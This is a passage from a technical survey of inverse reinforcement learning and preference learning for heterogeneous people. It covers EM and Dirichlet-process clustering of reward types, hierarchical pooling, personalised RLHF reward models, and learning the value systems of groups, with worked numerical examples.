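| EM with K = 3 | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| EM with K = 6 | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior on rewards | 0.36 | 3.1 |

EM did worst when the analysts gave it the correct number of types. It usually merged two of the drivers, and fitting one reward function to both was much worse than not grouping at all. When allowed six types, it could assign the third driver to a separate type. Both versions of EM still did worse than separate estimation, so grouping helped only when the groups were right.

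A third test used 12 trajectories from four players of a *Mario Bros* game. One was good at both collecting coins and killing enemies, one only collected coins, one only killed enemies, and one avoided both. The Dirichlet process method found five types. It put one of the coin collector's games with the all-round player's and split the enemy killer's games between two types with similar reward functions. EM with K = 4 used only three types and mixed up three of the players, even though Choi and Kim restarted it 100 times.

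Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, combined the idea with the maximum-entropy method, partly to avoid the distortion caused when some actions lead to more branches than others. Rerunning maximum-entropy IRL after every change in the grouping would be slow, so they wrote the whole task as one optimisation. Within each type, the distribution over trajectories should have the highest entropy possible while matching the type's feature counts. The shares of the types should have the lowest entropy, which favours fewer types. This entropy is 0.69 for two equal types, 0.33 for a 90:10 split and zero for a single type.

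Arora and colleagues based their application on a visit to an onion-processing line, where workers used two techniques to find blemished onions. Some picked up and inspected each onion, and others rolled the onions on the belt to check many at once. The researchers simulated both techniques with a robot arm and two sets of weights on eight features. About 64 trajectories were enough to infer accurate rewards. Most runs found two types, though a few found only one.

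They then had the robot sort 24 onions, 12 of them blemished, using each set of learned rewards. It removed three blemished onions by inspection, compared with four for the simulated expert and two for the robot using Choi and Kim's method. It removed six by rolling, compared with eight for the expert and five for Choi and Kim's method. The two methods differ by only one onion in each case, which is weak evidence that one is better. The example also shows how loosely researchers in this field use the word "goal". All the workers wanted to remove the blemished onions, and the two reward functions differ because one of the eight features is checking several onions at once.

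More recent methods keep the same structure but change its components. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the linear reward with a neural network. All types share the network's first layers, and each type has its own final part. A Chinese restaurant process adds types as the data require them. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) ran a Dirichlet process sampler on a simulated 10 × 10 grid with two reward types. It recovered the grouping perfectly, scoring 1 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement between two groupings and is 0 for agreement at chance level. Their comparison method scored 0, but it fits a single reward function to everyone, and any method that puts everyone in one group scores 0 on such a test.

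### Students and hospital patients

The methods of Choi and Kim and of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues suit problems with a modest number of distinct states. A hospital patient's state consists of many continuous measurements, and nobody has a reliable table of transition probabilities between such states. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2024) reports that an earlier application of EM to students' decisions used only 17 discrete features, and introduces a version for 142 continuous ones. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) includes that work and extends it to hospital records.

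The method, EM-EDM, keeps the expectation step but changes the refit. For each type, it trains a neural network to choose actions so that the resulting states and actions resemble those in the type's records. This procedure, energy-based distribution matching (EDM), needs no transition probabilities, but it returns only a policy for each type, not an explicit reward function. Islam interprets the types as having different reward functions, but the fitted model would look the same if the students had different habits and the same goal.

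The students were undergraduates who used a tutoring program for probability. Before each problem, they chose whether to solve it alone, study a worked solution, or work through it with the program. Of the 128 students, Islam treated the 53 who had gained most from the course as the experts. With four types, EM-EDM predicted 80% of their choices in cross-validation, compared with 74% for a single policy fitted to everyone. In a harder test, Islam trained both models on 24 students from one year and predicted the choices of 29 students from the next. EM-EDM predicted 75% of those choices, and the single policy predicted 67%.

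Using several types instead of a single policy gave mixed results on three sets of records from hospitals treating patients at risk of septic shock. On MIMIC-III, the largest dataset, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.63 to 0.78. On CCHS it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.61. On the Mayo Clinic's records it rose from 0.70 to 0.80, but another measure of predictive accuracy got worse. Islam attributes the difference to the smaller size of the CCHS and Mayo datasets. The recorded actions are treatments, so a type might reflect what the clinicians wanted, what the patients wanted, or how ill the patients were.

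Islam also questions whether a person belongs to one type throughout. A student may begin a session by asking for help and later prefer to work alone, and a clinician's priorities change as a patient recovers. Another method, THEMES, divides each record into phases and sorts the phases into types. It predicted decisions better than the methods that assumed fixed rewards, both for students and on all three hospital datasets. Its types describe situations as much as people, so an analyst has to add up each person's phases before comparing doctors with patients.

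### Why the groups may be wrong

Each round of EM raises the likelihood of the data or leaves it unchanged, but EM can stop before it reaches the best solution. For example, if all types start with the same reward function, every record fits every type equally well, so the refit gives each type the pooled reward function and later rounds change nothing. Random starting values prevent this, but EM can still settle on other poor solutions, as the highway and *Mario Bros* results show. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) proposes a better starting point, found by clustering the demonstrations by their features before EM begins. Mistakes in behaviour-based clustering matter less here because EM can still correct them.

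When each person's record is short, different populations can produce the same data, and no starting point can solve this problem. Suppose everyone in the treatment example makes two choices. Then 37% of people choose the aggressive treatment twice, 29% choose it once and 34% never choose it. A population split 50:50 between types with Δ = 1.7 and Δ = −1.4 would produce the same percentages. The average of Δ is −0.5 in the example's population and +0.1 in the 50:50 population, so the hospital could not tell which treatment is better on average, however many people it studied. A third choice from each person would barely distinguish the two, since 27% of people in the example's population and 30% in the 50:50 population would choose the aggressive treatment all three times. In Choi and Kim's grid experiments, too, neither EM nor the Dirichlet process did better than separate estimation when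 there were only a few trajectories for each reward function.

The number of types is hard to determine for a related reason. An extra type can always be fitted to some chance pattern in the data, so the best achievable likelihood never falls as K rises. If everyone were indifferent between the two treatments, a quarter of people would still make the same choice three times in a row, and a model with more types could describe them as strongly preferring one treatment. Testing the model on people who were not used to fit it partly guards against this. Islam increased the number of types until one was empty or the likelihood barely improved. This gave four types for 53 students but five for the 24 students from the first year, and two of those five had only two members each. If the types were a stable feature of the students, the smaller sample should not have contained more of them.

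With a Dirichlet process, the analyst still influences the number of types by choosing α. When α = 1, the expected number of types under the prior is about three among 10 people and between seven and eight among 1,000. The connected groups that CoMI-IRL finds likewise depend on how finely the analyst divides the network. Mone and colleagues settle this by looking for groups that remain stable across several levels of detail.

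An analysis can easily miss small groups. If type B made up 5% of the population instead of 30%, a person who chose the gentle treatment twice would still have a 59% probability of being type A. Although that probability is correct, an analyst who assigned each person to the most probable type would put everybody in type A, and the results would omit the people whom the aggressive treatment harms most. Methods that prefer fewer types make this more likely. In Arora and colleagues' optimisation, it is also harder to move a trajectory out of a type with many members, because the gradient that would reassign it shrinks as the type grows.

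Finally, real types need not match any stakeholder group, and the mismatch can be large. In the earlier example, where type A makes up 90% of the doctors and 50% of the patients, the adjusted Rand index between true types and roles is only 0.16. Guessing a person's role from their type would be right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Islam found no difference between the four types of student in test scores, learning gains or time spent. However, all 53 students had been selected for doing well, so the result is weak evidence about whether the types would matter in an ordinary class.

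Successful tests on simulated data don't show that real people fall into distinct types, because the researchers create the types and then check whether the method finds them. A hospital that already knows people's roles can keep the same types for everyone but give each role its own shares. To do this, it averages zᵢₖ separately over the doctors and over the patients, and uses each average as the prior for that role. With enough choices per person, this would recover the 90% and the 50%.

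## Modelling individual variation within a group

Sorting people into types misses smaller differences within each type. Two patients who both dislike side effects may differ in how much benefit they would give up to avoid them. A hierarchical model can capture these differences by drawing each person's weights from a continuous group distribution. The distribution and the individual weights are estimated together, so data from one patient also improve the estimates for the others.

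### Combining one person's choices with the group's

Suppose the weight that patients put on side effects has a mean of μ = −1 and a variance between people of τ² = 1. One patient's own choices suggest a weight of ŵ = −3, with an error variance of s². If the weights and the errors are both Gaussian, Bayes' rule gives

P(w | ŵ) ∝ exp(−(w − μ)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(ŵ − w)² / 2s²)

The most probable weight is the one at which the pull towards the group mean equals the pull towards the patient's own estimate:

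(w − μ) / τ² = (ŵ − w) / s²

Solving for w gives

w = μ + k(ŵ − μ), where k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

With an error variance of 1, k is 0.5 and the combined estimate is −2. With an error variance of 0.25, k is 0.8 and the combined estimate is −2.6. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because the result lies between the group mean and the estimate from the patient's own choices.

Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, a comparison is most informative when the patient finds the two options almost equally good. If the options differ by one unit of side effects, each such comparison adds about 1/4 to 1/s², where s² is the error variance. Reaching s² = 1 therefore takes about four such comparisons, and reaching s² = 0.25 takes about 16. The estimate for a patient who has answered nothing is the group mean, and it moves towards their own choices as answers accumulate.

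When s² = 1, partial pooling halves the average squared error across the group, from 1 to 0.5, but not everyone benefits. For a patient whose true weight is a distance d from the group mean, the expected squared error is 0.25 + 0.25d². Pooling reduces the error only if d is below 1.73, which is true of about 92% of a Gaussian group. A patient with a true weight of −5 would get an estimate of −3 on average, and the expected squared error would rise from 1 to 4.25. A wrong treatment might harm such patients most. A distribution with heavier tails than the Gaussian, such as Student's t, pulls extreme estimates less strongly toward the group mean.

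The estimate also depends on which group the analyst assigns the patient to. If that group's mean were −3, the patient's estimate would stay at −3 however large the error. Two people who give identical answers can therefore get different reward functions because one is labelled a doctor and the other a patient. Group labels make estimates more accurate on average, but they matter most for people who have given few answers.

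A hierarchical model estimates the variance between people directly, in effect by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the separate estimates. A plot of the individual estimates would show the wrong spread for the population. If the true variance between patients (τ²) and the error variance (s²) are both 1, the separate estimates have a variance of 2, because they include the errors, and the partially pooled estimates have a variance of only 0.5.

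### A prior on how well people pursue their goals

In one version of Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's hierarchical model, each demonstrator's rewards are positive and add up to 1 across all states. Choices alone cannot separate the size of the rewards from the consistency β. This constraint separates them, but only by assuming that every demonstrator has the same total reward.

They considered the Boltzmann rule itself "rather awkward and hard to justify". In a second model they replaced it with a prior on how close to optimal each demonstrator is. The calculation has four steps:

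1. Use the demonstration to infer which policies the person might be following, and sample some of them.
2. For every sampled policy and every candidate reward function, compute the loss. This is the most that someone with that reward function could lose, from any starting state, by following the policy instead of the optimal one.
3. Choose a prior over the size of the loss, ε. An exponential prior makes small losses the most likely.
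4. For each ε, divide the probability evenly among the reward functions whose loss is below ε. Then average over ε and over the sampled policies.

Suppose a doctor's policy has a loss of 0 under one candidate reward function, 0.5 under another and 2 under a third. With an exponential prior whose mean is 0.5, the three get probabilities of 81%, 18% and 1%. This method doesn't require the analyst to assume what form the doctor's mistakes take. But the optimality prior doesn't resolve the ambiguity of IRL. A constant reward function makes every policy optimal, so the analyst still has to give it a low prior probability.

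Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proved a bound on the error that comes from using only K sampled policies. For a finite set of reward functions with values between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated value of a state is at most

(2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K)

With γ = 0.95 and 10,000 samples, this is 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 20. More samples reduce only this computational error and cannot make up for a short demonstration.

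They tested both models on a simulated chain of five states. When demonstrations were long, the optimality prior needed far fewer samples than the Boltzmann version. The Boltzmann version draws reward functions at random, and few of these fit a long demonstration well, whereas the optimality version starts from policies that already fit it. In another test, they divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks. The hierarchical model's advantage over a method that imitated the behaviour grew with the number of tasks. The multi-task comparisons used the Boltzmann version, so these comparisons provide little evidence about how well the optimality prior works for a group of different people.

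### Random coefficients and repeated choices in economics

In mixed logit models, economists call the weights that vary between people random coefficients. A Gaussian can be a poor distribution for them. For example, if the weight on side effects is Gaussian with a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, the model implies that 16% of patients like side effects. Economists therefore often use a lognormal distribution for the size of such a weight, so that the weight has the same sign for everyone.

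Like IRL, dynamic discrete choice models extend this to decisions with later consequences. At each decision, they add a random value to each option, which the person knows and the analyst does not. If these values follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities take the Boltzmann form. Many models also assume that people belong to a few unobserved types with different preferences.

Identifying unobserved types usually requires repeated observations of the same people (panel data). Two choices per person were not enough in the treatment example because they provide only two independent numbers about the population, and a model with two types has three unknowns: the share of one type and a choice probability for each type. A third choice provides the third number. In general, K types require 2K − 1 repetitions of the same two-option decision, if a person's choices do not influence each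 other.

Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, studied people whose circumstances change between decisions. Three periods are enough to identify the types in a simple case where circumstances evolve in the same way for every type. The circumstances must take at least as many values as there are types, and the types must respond to them differently enough. A patient who keeps choosing the gentle treatment may prefer it, or may have become used to it. If past choices affect present ones, the paper's result requires at least six periods and assumes that the rules of behaviour stay the same over time.

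Under stronger assumptions, one choice per person can be enough. *The Random Coefficients Logit Model Is Identified* (Fox, Kim and colleagues, 2012) proves that such data can identify the distribution of weights if the options' attributes vary continuously and choices follow the logit formula. The analyst would know how common each set of weights is but would still know little about any one person. Kasahara and Shimotsu's result recovers each type's choice probabilities, but inferring a reward function from these is ambiguous in the same ways as IRL with a single expert.

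### Learning the dimensions of variation

All of these models require a list of features, such as side effects and blood pressure, but nobody has a complete list of what people care about in chatbot answers. Latent-variable models instead use neural networks to learn how people differ. An *encoder* summarises a few of a person's demonstrations or comparisons as a vector z. A *decoder* then computes a reward R(s,a,z), so people with different values of z get different reward functions from the same network.

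*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* by Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) was an early version of this approach for demonstrations. In its simulated navigation and robot experiments, z represented the task a demonstrator was performing, and the encoder inferred z from a single demonstration. The same method can represent different people's goals.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, applied the idea to comparisons. Their method, variational preference learning (VPL), needs several labelled comparisons from each person, which ordinary datasets contain if they record who gave each answer. The encoder returns a Gaussian distribution q over z for each person, and training maximises

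average log-probability of the person's answers given z − κ × KL(q(z | answers) ‖ N(0, I))

The KL term measures how far the person's distribution, q, is from a standard Gaussian, and κ weights that distance. In one dimension, if q has mean m and variance v, the penalty is κ × ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v). This is zero if q is the standard Gaussian and 0.60κ if m = 1 and v = 0.5. The KL term works similarly to partial pooling, because it keeps z near the common prior unless the person's answers justify moving it. Poddar and colleagues then trained a single policy that takes z as an input. For a new user, the system infers z from a few labelled comparisons and runs the policy with that value.

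### Personal weights on shared reward functions

In 2025, several groups of researchers proposed a simpler model, with the same linear form as standard IRL but with learned features:

Rᵢ(x,y) = wᵢ · φ(x,y)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, φ is a network that computes several base rewards, and wᵢ contains person i's weights. The analyst trains φ and everyone's weights together. For a new person, the analyst keeps φ fixed and fits only that person's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which avoids the poor local solutions that joint training can reach.

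Assuming that people differ in only a few ways reduces the data needed to learn their rewards. If 1,000 people rate 1,000 items, the full table of scores has a million entries. But if each person's scores are a weighted sum of five base rewards, about 10,000 numbers determine the whole table. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, analysed such low-rank tables under the Bradley–Terry model. They showed that learning everyone's scores together takes far fewer comparisons per person than ranking the items separately for each person. They also derived confidence intervals for individual scores and rankings.

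The number of people in the training data matters as well. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a bound on the gap between a model's prediction loss on the training data and its loss in the whole population. For m people who give n answers each, the main part of the bound is proportional to the square root of

(variance within people / n + variance between people) / m

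Suppose the loss has a variance of 0.2 within people and 0.05 between them, and the budget allows 1,000 answers. The square root in the bound is 0.016 with one answer from each of 1,000 people, 0.026 with ten from each of 100, and 0.072 with 100 from each of ten. The bound is therefore smallest when the answers come from as many people as possible. However, the loss can still be large when the gap is small, and one answer per person gives little information about individual weights.

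Barreto and colleagues also tested whether the base rewards must be learned from data that identifies who gave each answer. Their simulated users liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. After ten answers from a new user, their model predicted about 70% of that user's preferences. When they instead trained one reward model on everyone's pooled answers and adapted only its last layer to each user, it did no better than the unadapted model. Pooling had discarded the information that distinguishes people, and a new user's ten answers were not enough to restore it.

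### How many answers a new person must give

Researchers report useful results with as few as four answers from a new person, but the evidence for such small numbers is weaker for real people than for simulated ones. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested a low-rank model on 1,000 new simulated users, 20 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, and 643 participants in PRISM, a dataset of conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on real people and added its own method, which learns starting weights that work well after a single update on a new person's answers. These starting weights act like a group mean, since the weights for someone with few answers stay close to them.

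The table gives the accuracy of the predictions for new people.

| Test | Answers per new person | Pooled reward | Personal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues, simulated users with very diverse goals | 9 | 86% | 93% |
| Bose and colleagues, Reddit | 50 | 60% | 66% |
| Bose and colleagues, PRISM | about 4 | 61% | 71% |
| Cai and colleagues, Reddit, own method | 50 | 68% | 70% |
| Cai and colleagues, PRISM, own method | about 3 conversations | 64% | 65% |
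| Cai and colleagues, PRISM, LoRe | about 3 conversations | 64% | 63% |

The simulated users suit the low-rank model perfectly, because Bose and colleagues created each one as a weighted sum of ten existing reward models. On PRISM, the two papers' results for the same method, LoRe, differ by about eight points. Cai and colleagues were testing a competing method, and differences in training may explain part of the gap. But the gap is much larger than the one-point gain of their own method, so the PRISM results do not show that four answers are enough. The Reddit results are more consistent, but there the personal models needed 50 answers to gain two to six points.

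In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) choose each comparison based on the person's earlier answers. If those answers already show how much someone likes detail but not how much they like humour, the next two responses they compare should differ mainly in humour. The method needs 10 to 20 of these comparisons. In a test with real users, people preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

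To stabilise the estimates, Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, which is equivalent to using a Gaussian prior with a mean of zero. A new person's estimate therefore starts from indifference between all responses rather than from the group's average preferences. They also point out that an analyst can mix the base rewards in any reversible way and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any predictions, so a personal weight of 0.3 on the second base reward has no fixed meaning, even when the model predicts the person's choices well.

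Accuracy also varies widely between people. In Cai and colleagues' tests on PRISM, their method predicted only 38% of the choices of the worst-served tenth of new users, where guessing would give 50%. Part of this shortfall is due to chance, because each user supplies only a few test comparisons and the worst-served tenth are picked by their scores. To help these users, Cai and colleagues gave more weight in training to people whose choices the model predicted badly, but this raised the figure only from 37% to 38%.

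Some systems may not need labelled answers from the user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports that a ranking method that uses no such answers performed as well as VPL, the strongest factorised reward model in the comparison, on three datasets in which the same users appear repeatedly. In Bose and colleagues' tests on PRISM, however, VPL did worse than the pooled model for new users, so which method performs best depends heavily on the dataset.

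### When the model ignores individual differences

A latent-variable model can fit its training data without using z, a failure called posterior collapse. The KL term penalises giving people different values of z, and a powerful decoder can often predict most answers from the prompt and responses alone. Training may then give everyone the same distribution over z, which reduces the KL term to zero and leaves a pooled reward function. In 2019, Yu and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by adding a term to the objective that favours high mutual information between z and the behaviour.

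Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often collapses. They simulated four types of user, each judging responses by a different criterion: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. VPL collapsed with both language models and all three values of κ that they tried. It predicted about 57% of choices, the same as a pooled reward model.

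Their diagnostic test reverses all of a user's choices, which creates an imaginary user with opposite preferences. A collapsed model gives both users the same z. In a working model, the mean of z roughly changes sign between the two users and its variance stays the same. Kim and Kim added a training term that encourages this pattern, and also changed the encoder and decoder. The new model avoided collapse in every setting and predicted about 62% of choices.

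Avoiding collapse did not always improve predictions. With only two types of user, VPL kept most dimensions of z active in some settings, but its accuracy was within about 0.1 points of the pooled model's. The encoder was responding to differences between people's data, but those differences were of little use for predicting their choices.

Collapse matters especially to an analyst studying disagreement, because a collapsed model makes a divided population look unanimous. The reversal test cannot show whether people really agree, since a model trained on people with identical goals would not use z either. The raw answers can help check this if people answer the same question more than once. If a person's repeated answers match each other more often than they match other people's, as in the treatment example, but z is the same for everyone, the model has missed real differences between people.

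## Separating what groups share from what they weigh differently

Since learned base rewards have no fixed meaning, an analyst who finds that doctors and patients weight one of them differently still doesn't know what they disagree about. One remedy is to give each base reward a name that people recognise, such as survival or quality of life. The formula stays the same:

Rᵢ(s,a) = wᵢ · R(s,a) = wᵢ₁R₁(s,a) + wᵢ₂R₂(s,a) + …

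The vector R has one component for each value and is the same for everyone. Only the weights wᵢ differ. If a doctor's weights on survival and quality of life are (0.7, 0.3) and a patient's are (0.4, 0.6), they agree about what each treatment does for quality of life but disagree about how much survival to trade for it. This interpretation holds only if R₂, the quality-of-life component, means the same thing to both.

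### Values, groundings and value systems

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) defines terms for this division. A *value* is only a label, such as "comfort". A *grounding* gives the labels a meaning in one domain by ranking the options according to how well they serve each value. A person's *value system* ranks the same options overall. The method assumes that a weighted sum of the grounding's components can reproduce this overall ranking, with positive weights that sum to 1.

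The *value system of a society* then consists of one grounding for everyone, a few sets of weights, and an assignment of each person to one of these sets. People with the same weights form a cluster. A cluster is a type in the earlier sense, except that each person is assigned to exactly one, without probabilities.

The analyst shows people pairs of options and asks, for each pair, which option better serves each value and which option they prefer overall. The answers about values determine the grounding, and the overall preferences determine the weights and the clusters.

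Three measures describe how good the result is. All of them use the discordance d, which is the share of pairs that two rankings order differently. For N people,

coherence of value v = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ d(common ranking for v, person i's ranking for v)

representativeness = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ d(ranking of i's cluster, person i's overall ranking)

conciseness = the smallest d between the overall rankings of any two clusters

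Coherence is high if people agree with the common meaning of a value, and a grounding's coherence is the average over its values. Representativeness is the share of a person's overall preferences that their cluster reproduces, averaged over people. Conciseness is low if two clusters are nearly duplicates. Giving everyone a separate cluster would maximise representativeness but usually make conciseness low, so the 2025 method maximises conciseness / (1 − representativeness). It considers only groundings with the highest possible coherence, so that it cannot fit the weights better by distorting what the values mean.

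The method fits the grounding and the weights together. Learning the grounding first and the weights afterwards would be simpler, but a small example in the paper's appendix shows why this can fail. Suppose three treatments have the following scores on two values: X has (1, 0), Y has (0, 1), and Z has either (0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7). Both versions of Z give the same ranking on each value, so people's answers about the values cannot distinguish them. If someone prefers X to Y and Y to Z, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this order with the first version. With the second, no weights work, because preferring X to Y requires the first weight to be larger and preferring Y to Z requires the second to be larger.

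Rankings also don't determine the units in which each value is measured, and the weights depend on those units. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. A city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Weighted 2 to 1, the totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the motorway, so the driver takes the motorway although it scores worse on efficiency. If the analyst measured efficiency in units one sixtieth of the size, the same choices would correspond to weights of 3% on efficiency and 97% on sustainability.

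Adding a constant to any component or scaling all components by the same factor leaves everyone's preferences unchanged, but scaling only one component changes them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore ask how much better one option serves a value than another, and prove that ideal answers determine each component up to an added constant on the options compared. The methods for societies use only judgments of which option is better, so the relative scale of the components also depends on overall choices and on how the analyst sets up the neural networks.

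### Three groups of train travellers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues (2025) applied their method to a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train journeys. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains). The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices. With three clusters, the average results over ten runs were as follows.

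| Main value of the cluster | People | Weights on time, cost and comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 81.6% |

Overall representativeness was 84.5%, compared with 80.7% for a single cluster. Business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster and 9% of the whole sample. People on shopping trips made up 16% of the cost cluster and 8% of the sample. The method had no access to trip purpose, so these differences are some evidence that the clusters are real. However, the number of clusters was partly Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' decision. The method always used the maximum number allowed, and two clusters scored best on its own criterion, but they chose three because three fitted people's choices noticeably better.

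Coherence was a perfect 1 for all three values, but the travellers never answered any questions about values. The researchers generated the answers by rule. The faster journey counted as better for time efficiency, the cheaper one as better for cost efficiency, and one with fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable. A coherence of 1 therefore means that the networks learned the researchers' definitions, and is no evidence that travellers share them.

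The definition of comfort also left 28% of the pairs unranked, because neither journey was better on both changes and headway, so the model could rank those pairs either way. With a single cluster, it put 99% of the weight on comfort, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it was exploiting this freedom. For the 262 people in the comfort cluster, "comfort" may likewise partly stand for whatever else predicted their choices.

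Requiring named values also made the fit worse. A single pooled reward function without them reproduced 96.4% of choices, compared with 84.5% for three clusters. Its components agreed with the definitions of the values at most about half the time. The paper reports no separate test data for this comparison, so overfitting may explain some of the gap. Even so, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the travellers' preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values.

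### Asking more questions while the policy is learned

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the method to sequences of decisions. People now compare trajectories, and each component of the grounding is a reward function whose total along a trajectory measures how well it serves the value. The algorithm, SVSL-P, works as follows:

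1. Fit a first grounding, set of weights and assignment to a fixed collection of comparisons, until coherence and representativeness both reach 0.85.
2. Act in the environment, each time using the weights of a randomly chosen cluster, and store what happens.
3. At regular intervals, show a random group of people pairs of the resulting trajectories. Ask both kinds of question about each pair.
4. Assign each person to the cluster that best reproduces their overall preferences.
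5. Adjust the reward functions and weights by gradient descent on a Bradley–Terry loss. Whenever coherence on some value falls below the best level seen so far, increase the penalty for errors on that value.
6. Train a single policy that takes weights as an input, so that each cluster can have its own behaviour. Return to step 2.

Steps 4 and 5 are a form of expectation-maximisation with all-or-nothing membership. Step 3 is included because reward functions that fit a fixed set of comparisons may be wrong about behaviour outside those comparisons.

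Both tests used synthetic decision problems and simulated people. In the first, a firefighter in a burning building balances professionalism (good practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). The problem has 400 states and five actions, and the 15 people have five sets of weights among them. In the second, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort, and the 28 people have 14 sets of weights among them.

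The comparison methods were the 2025 method, which involves no further questions, and PbMORL, which learns a reward vector and a policy for all possible weights. PbMORL requires someone to say what they would prefer under arbitrary weights, which a real person could hardly do. It also has no procedure for grouping people, so the researchers added one. The table gives averages over ten runs. Maximum loss is the largest gap in reward, under any set of weights, between the best available policies and the clusters' policies.

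| Measure | 2025 method | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter: representativeness | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Firefighter: coherence (professionalism, proximity) | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Firefighter: maximum loss | 46.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Car: representativeness | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Car: coherence (destination, safety, comfort) | 0.78, 0.68, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.89, 0.88, 0.75 |
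| Car: maximum loss | 18.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The firefighter results justify the extra questions because they show that a method can predict people's comparisons well and still infer reward functions that lead to bad policies. The 2025 method reproduced 92% of people's preferences, about as many as PbMORL, but the policies trained on its reward functions were useless.

The simulation had five sets of weights among the firefighters, and SVSL-P found four or five clusters. In the car problem, the simulation had 14 sets, but SVSL-P found only four to six clusters. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that different weights often lead to almost the same preferences, which would make some sets of weights impossible to separate. In some runs, two clusters with different weights led to the same policy.

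These results required a very large number of answers. Under the published settings for the firefighter problem, the algorithm stops 400 times, and each time it asks 11 of the 15 people to judge 300 pairs each. Each person therefore judges about 88,000 pairs on average and gives three answers per pair. The researchers say real applications would need fewer answers.

### Shared limits and shared tasks

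Groups can also share rules that limit what they do. For example, a treatment guideline may rule out certain drug combinations for everyone, whatever a patient's priorities are. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, model this with a common set of forbidden states C and separate weights for each type. Their method, MOCI, uses the maximum-entropy path model, except that paths through C have zero probability:

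P(ζ | C, wₖ) = exp(wₖ · f(ζ)) / Z(C, wₖ) if ζ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the sum of exp(wₖ · f) over all permitted paths. MOCI sorts the demonstrations into types and fits the weights by expectation-maximisation. It then tests whether forbidding a state that no demonstration visited would make the demonstrations more probable. Suppose 20% of each type's predicted paths pass through such a state. Forbidding it moves their probability to the remaining paths, so every demonstration becomes 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as probable and the average log-likelihood rises by 0.22. MOCI forbids the state that gives the largest rise, and stops when no state raises the log-likelihood by more than the analyst's chosen threshold. It would forbid the state in this example with a threshold of 0.05, but not with 0.5.

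Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small grids where water was forbidden. Two simulated experts, one that preferred walking on grass and one that preferred rocks, each supplied ten unlabelled paths. MOCI recovered both preferences. On a 5 × 5 grid, its mean squared error in identifying forbidden cells was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two methods that assume a single kind of expert.

But modelling two types was not the reason for the improvement. In a test with 50 random datasets, MOCI had an error of 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between datasets, which was more than 0.03. MOCI also marked some harmless cells as forbidden because neither expert had any reason to enter them. Similarly, a hospital treatment that everyone dislikes could look prohibited. Shah and colleagues propose using MOCI in cancer care, where patients would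 share toxicity limits but make their own trade-offs between survival and quality of life. They have not yet tested this.

An earlier approach gave people a common goal and separate styles. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, wrote the reward for strategy k as

Rₖ = R_task + αₖ R_strategy,k

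Two table-tennis players may both want to return the ball, for instance, but prefer different strokes. One neural network learns the task reward from everyone's demonstrations, and a separate network learns what is specific to each strategy. Chen and colleagues reported that, in two simulated tasks and a real table-tennis task, this method recovered both parts and imitated the strategies better than existing methods did.

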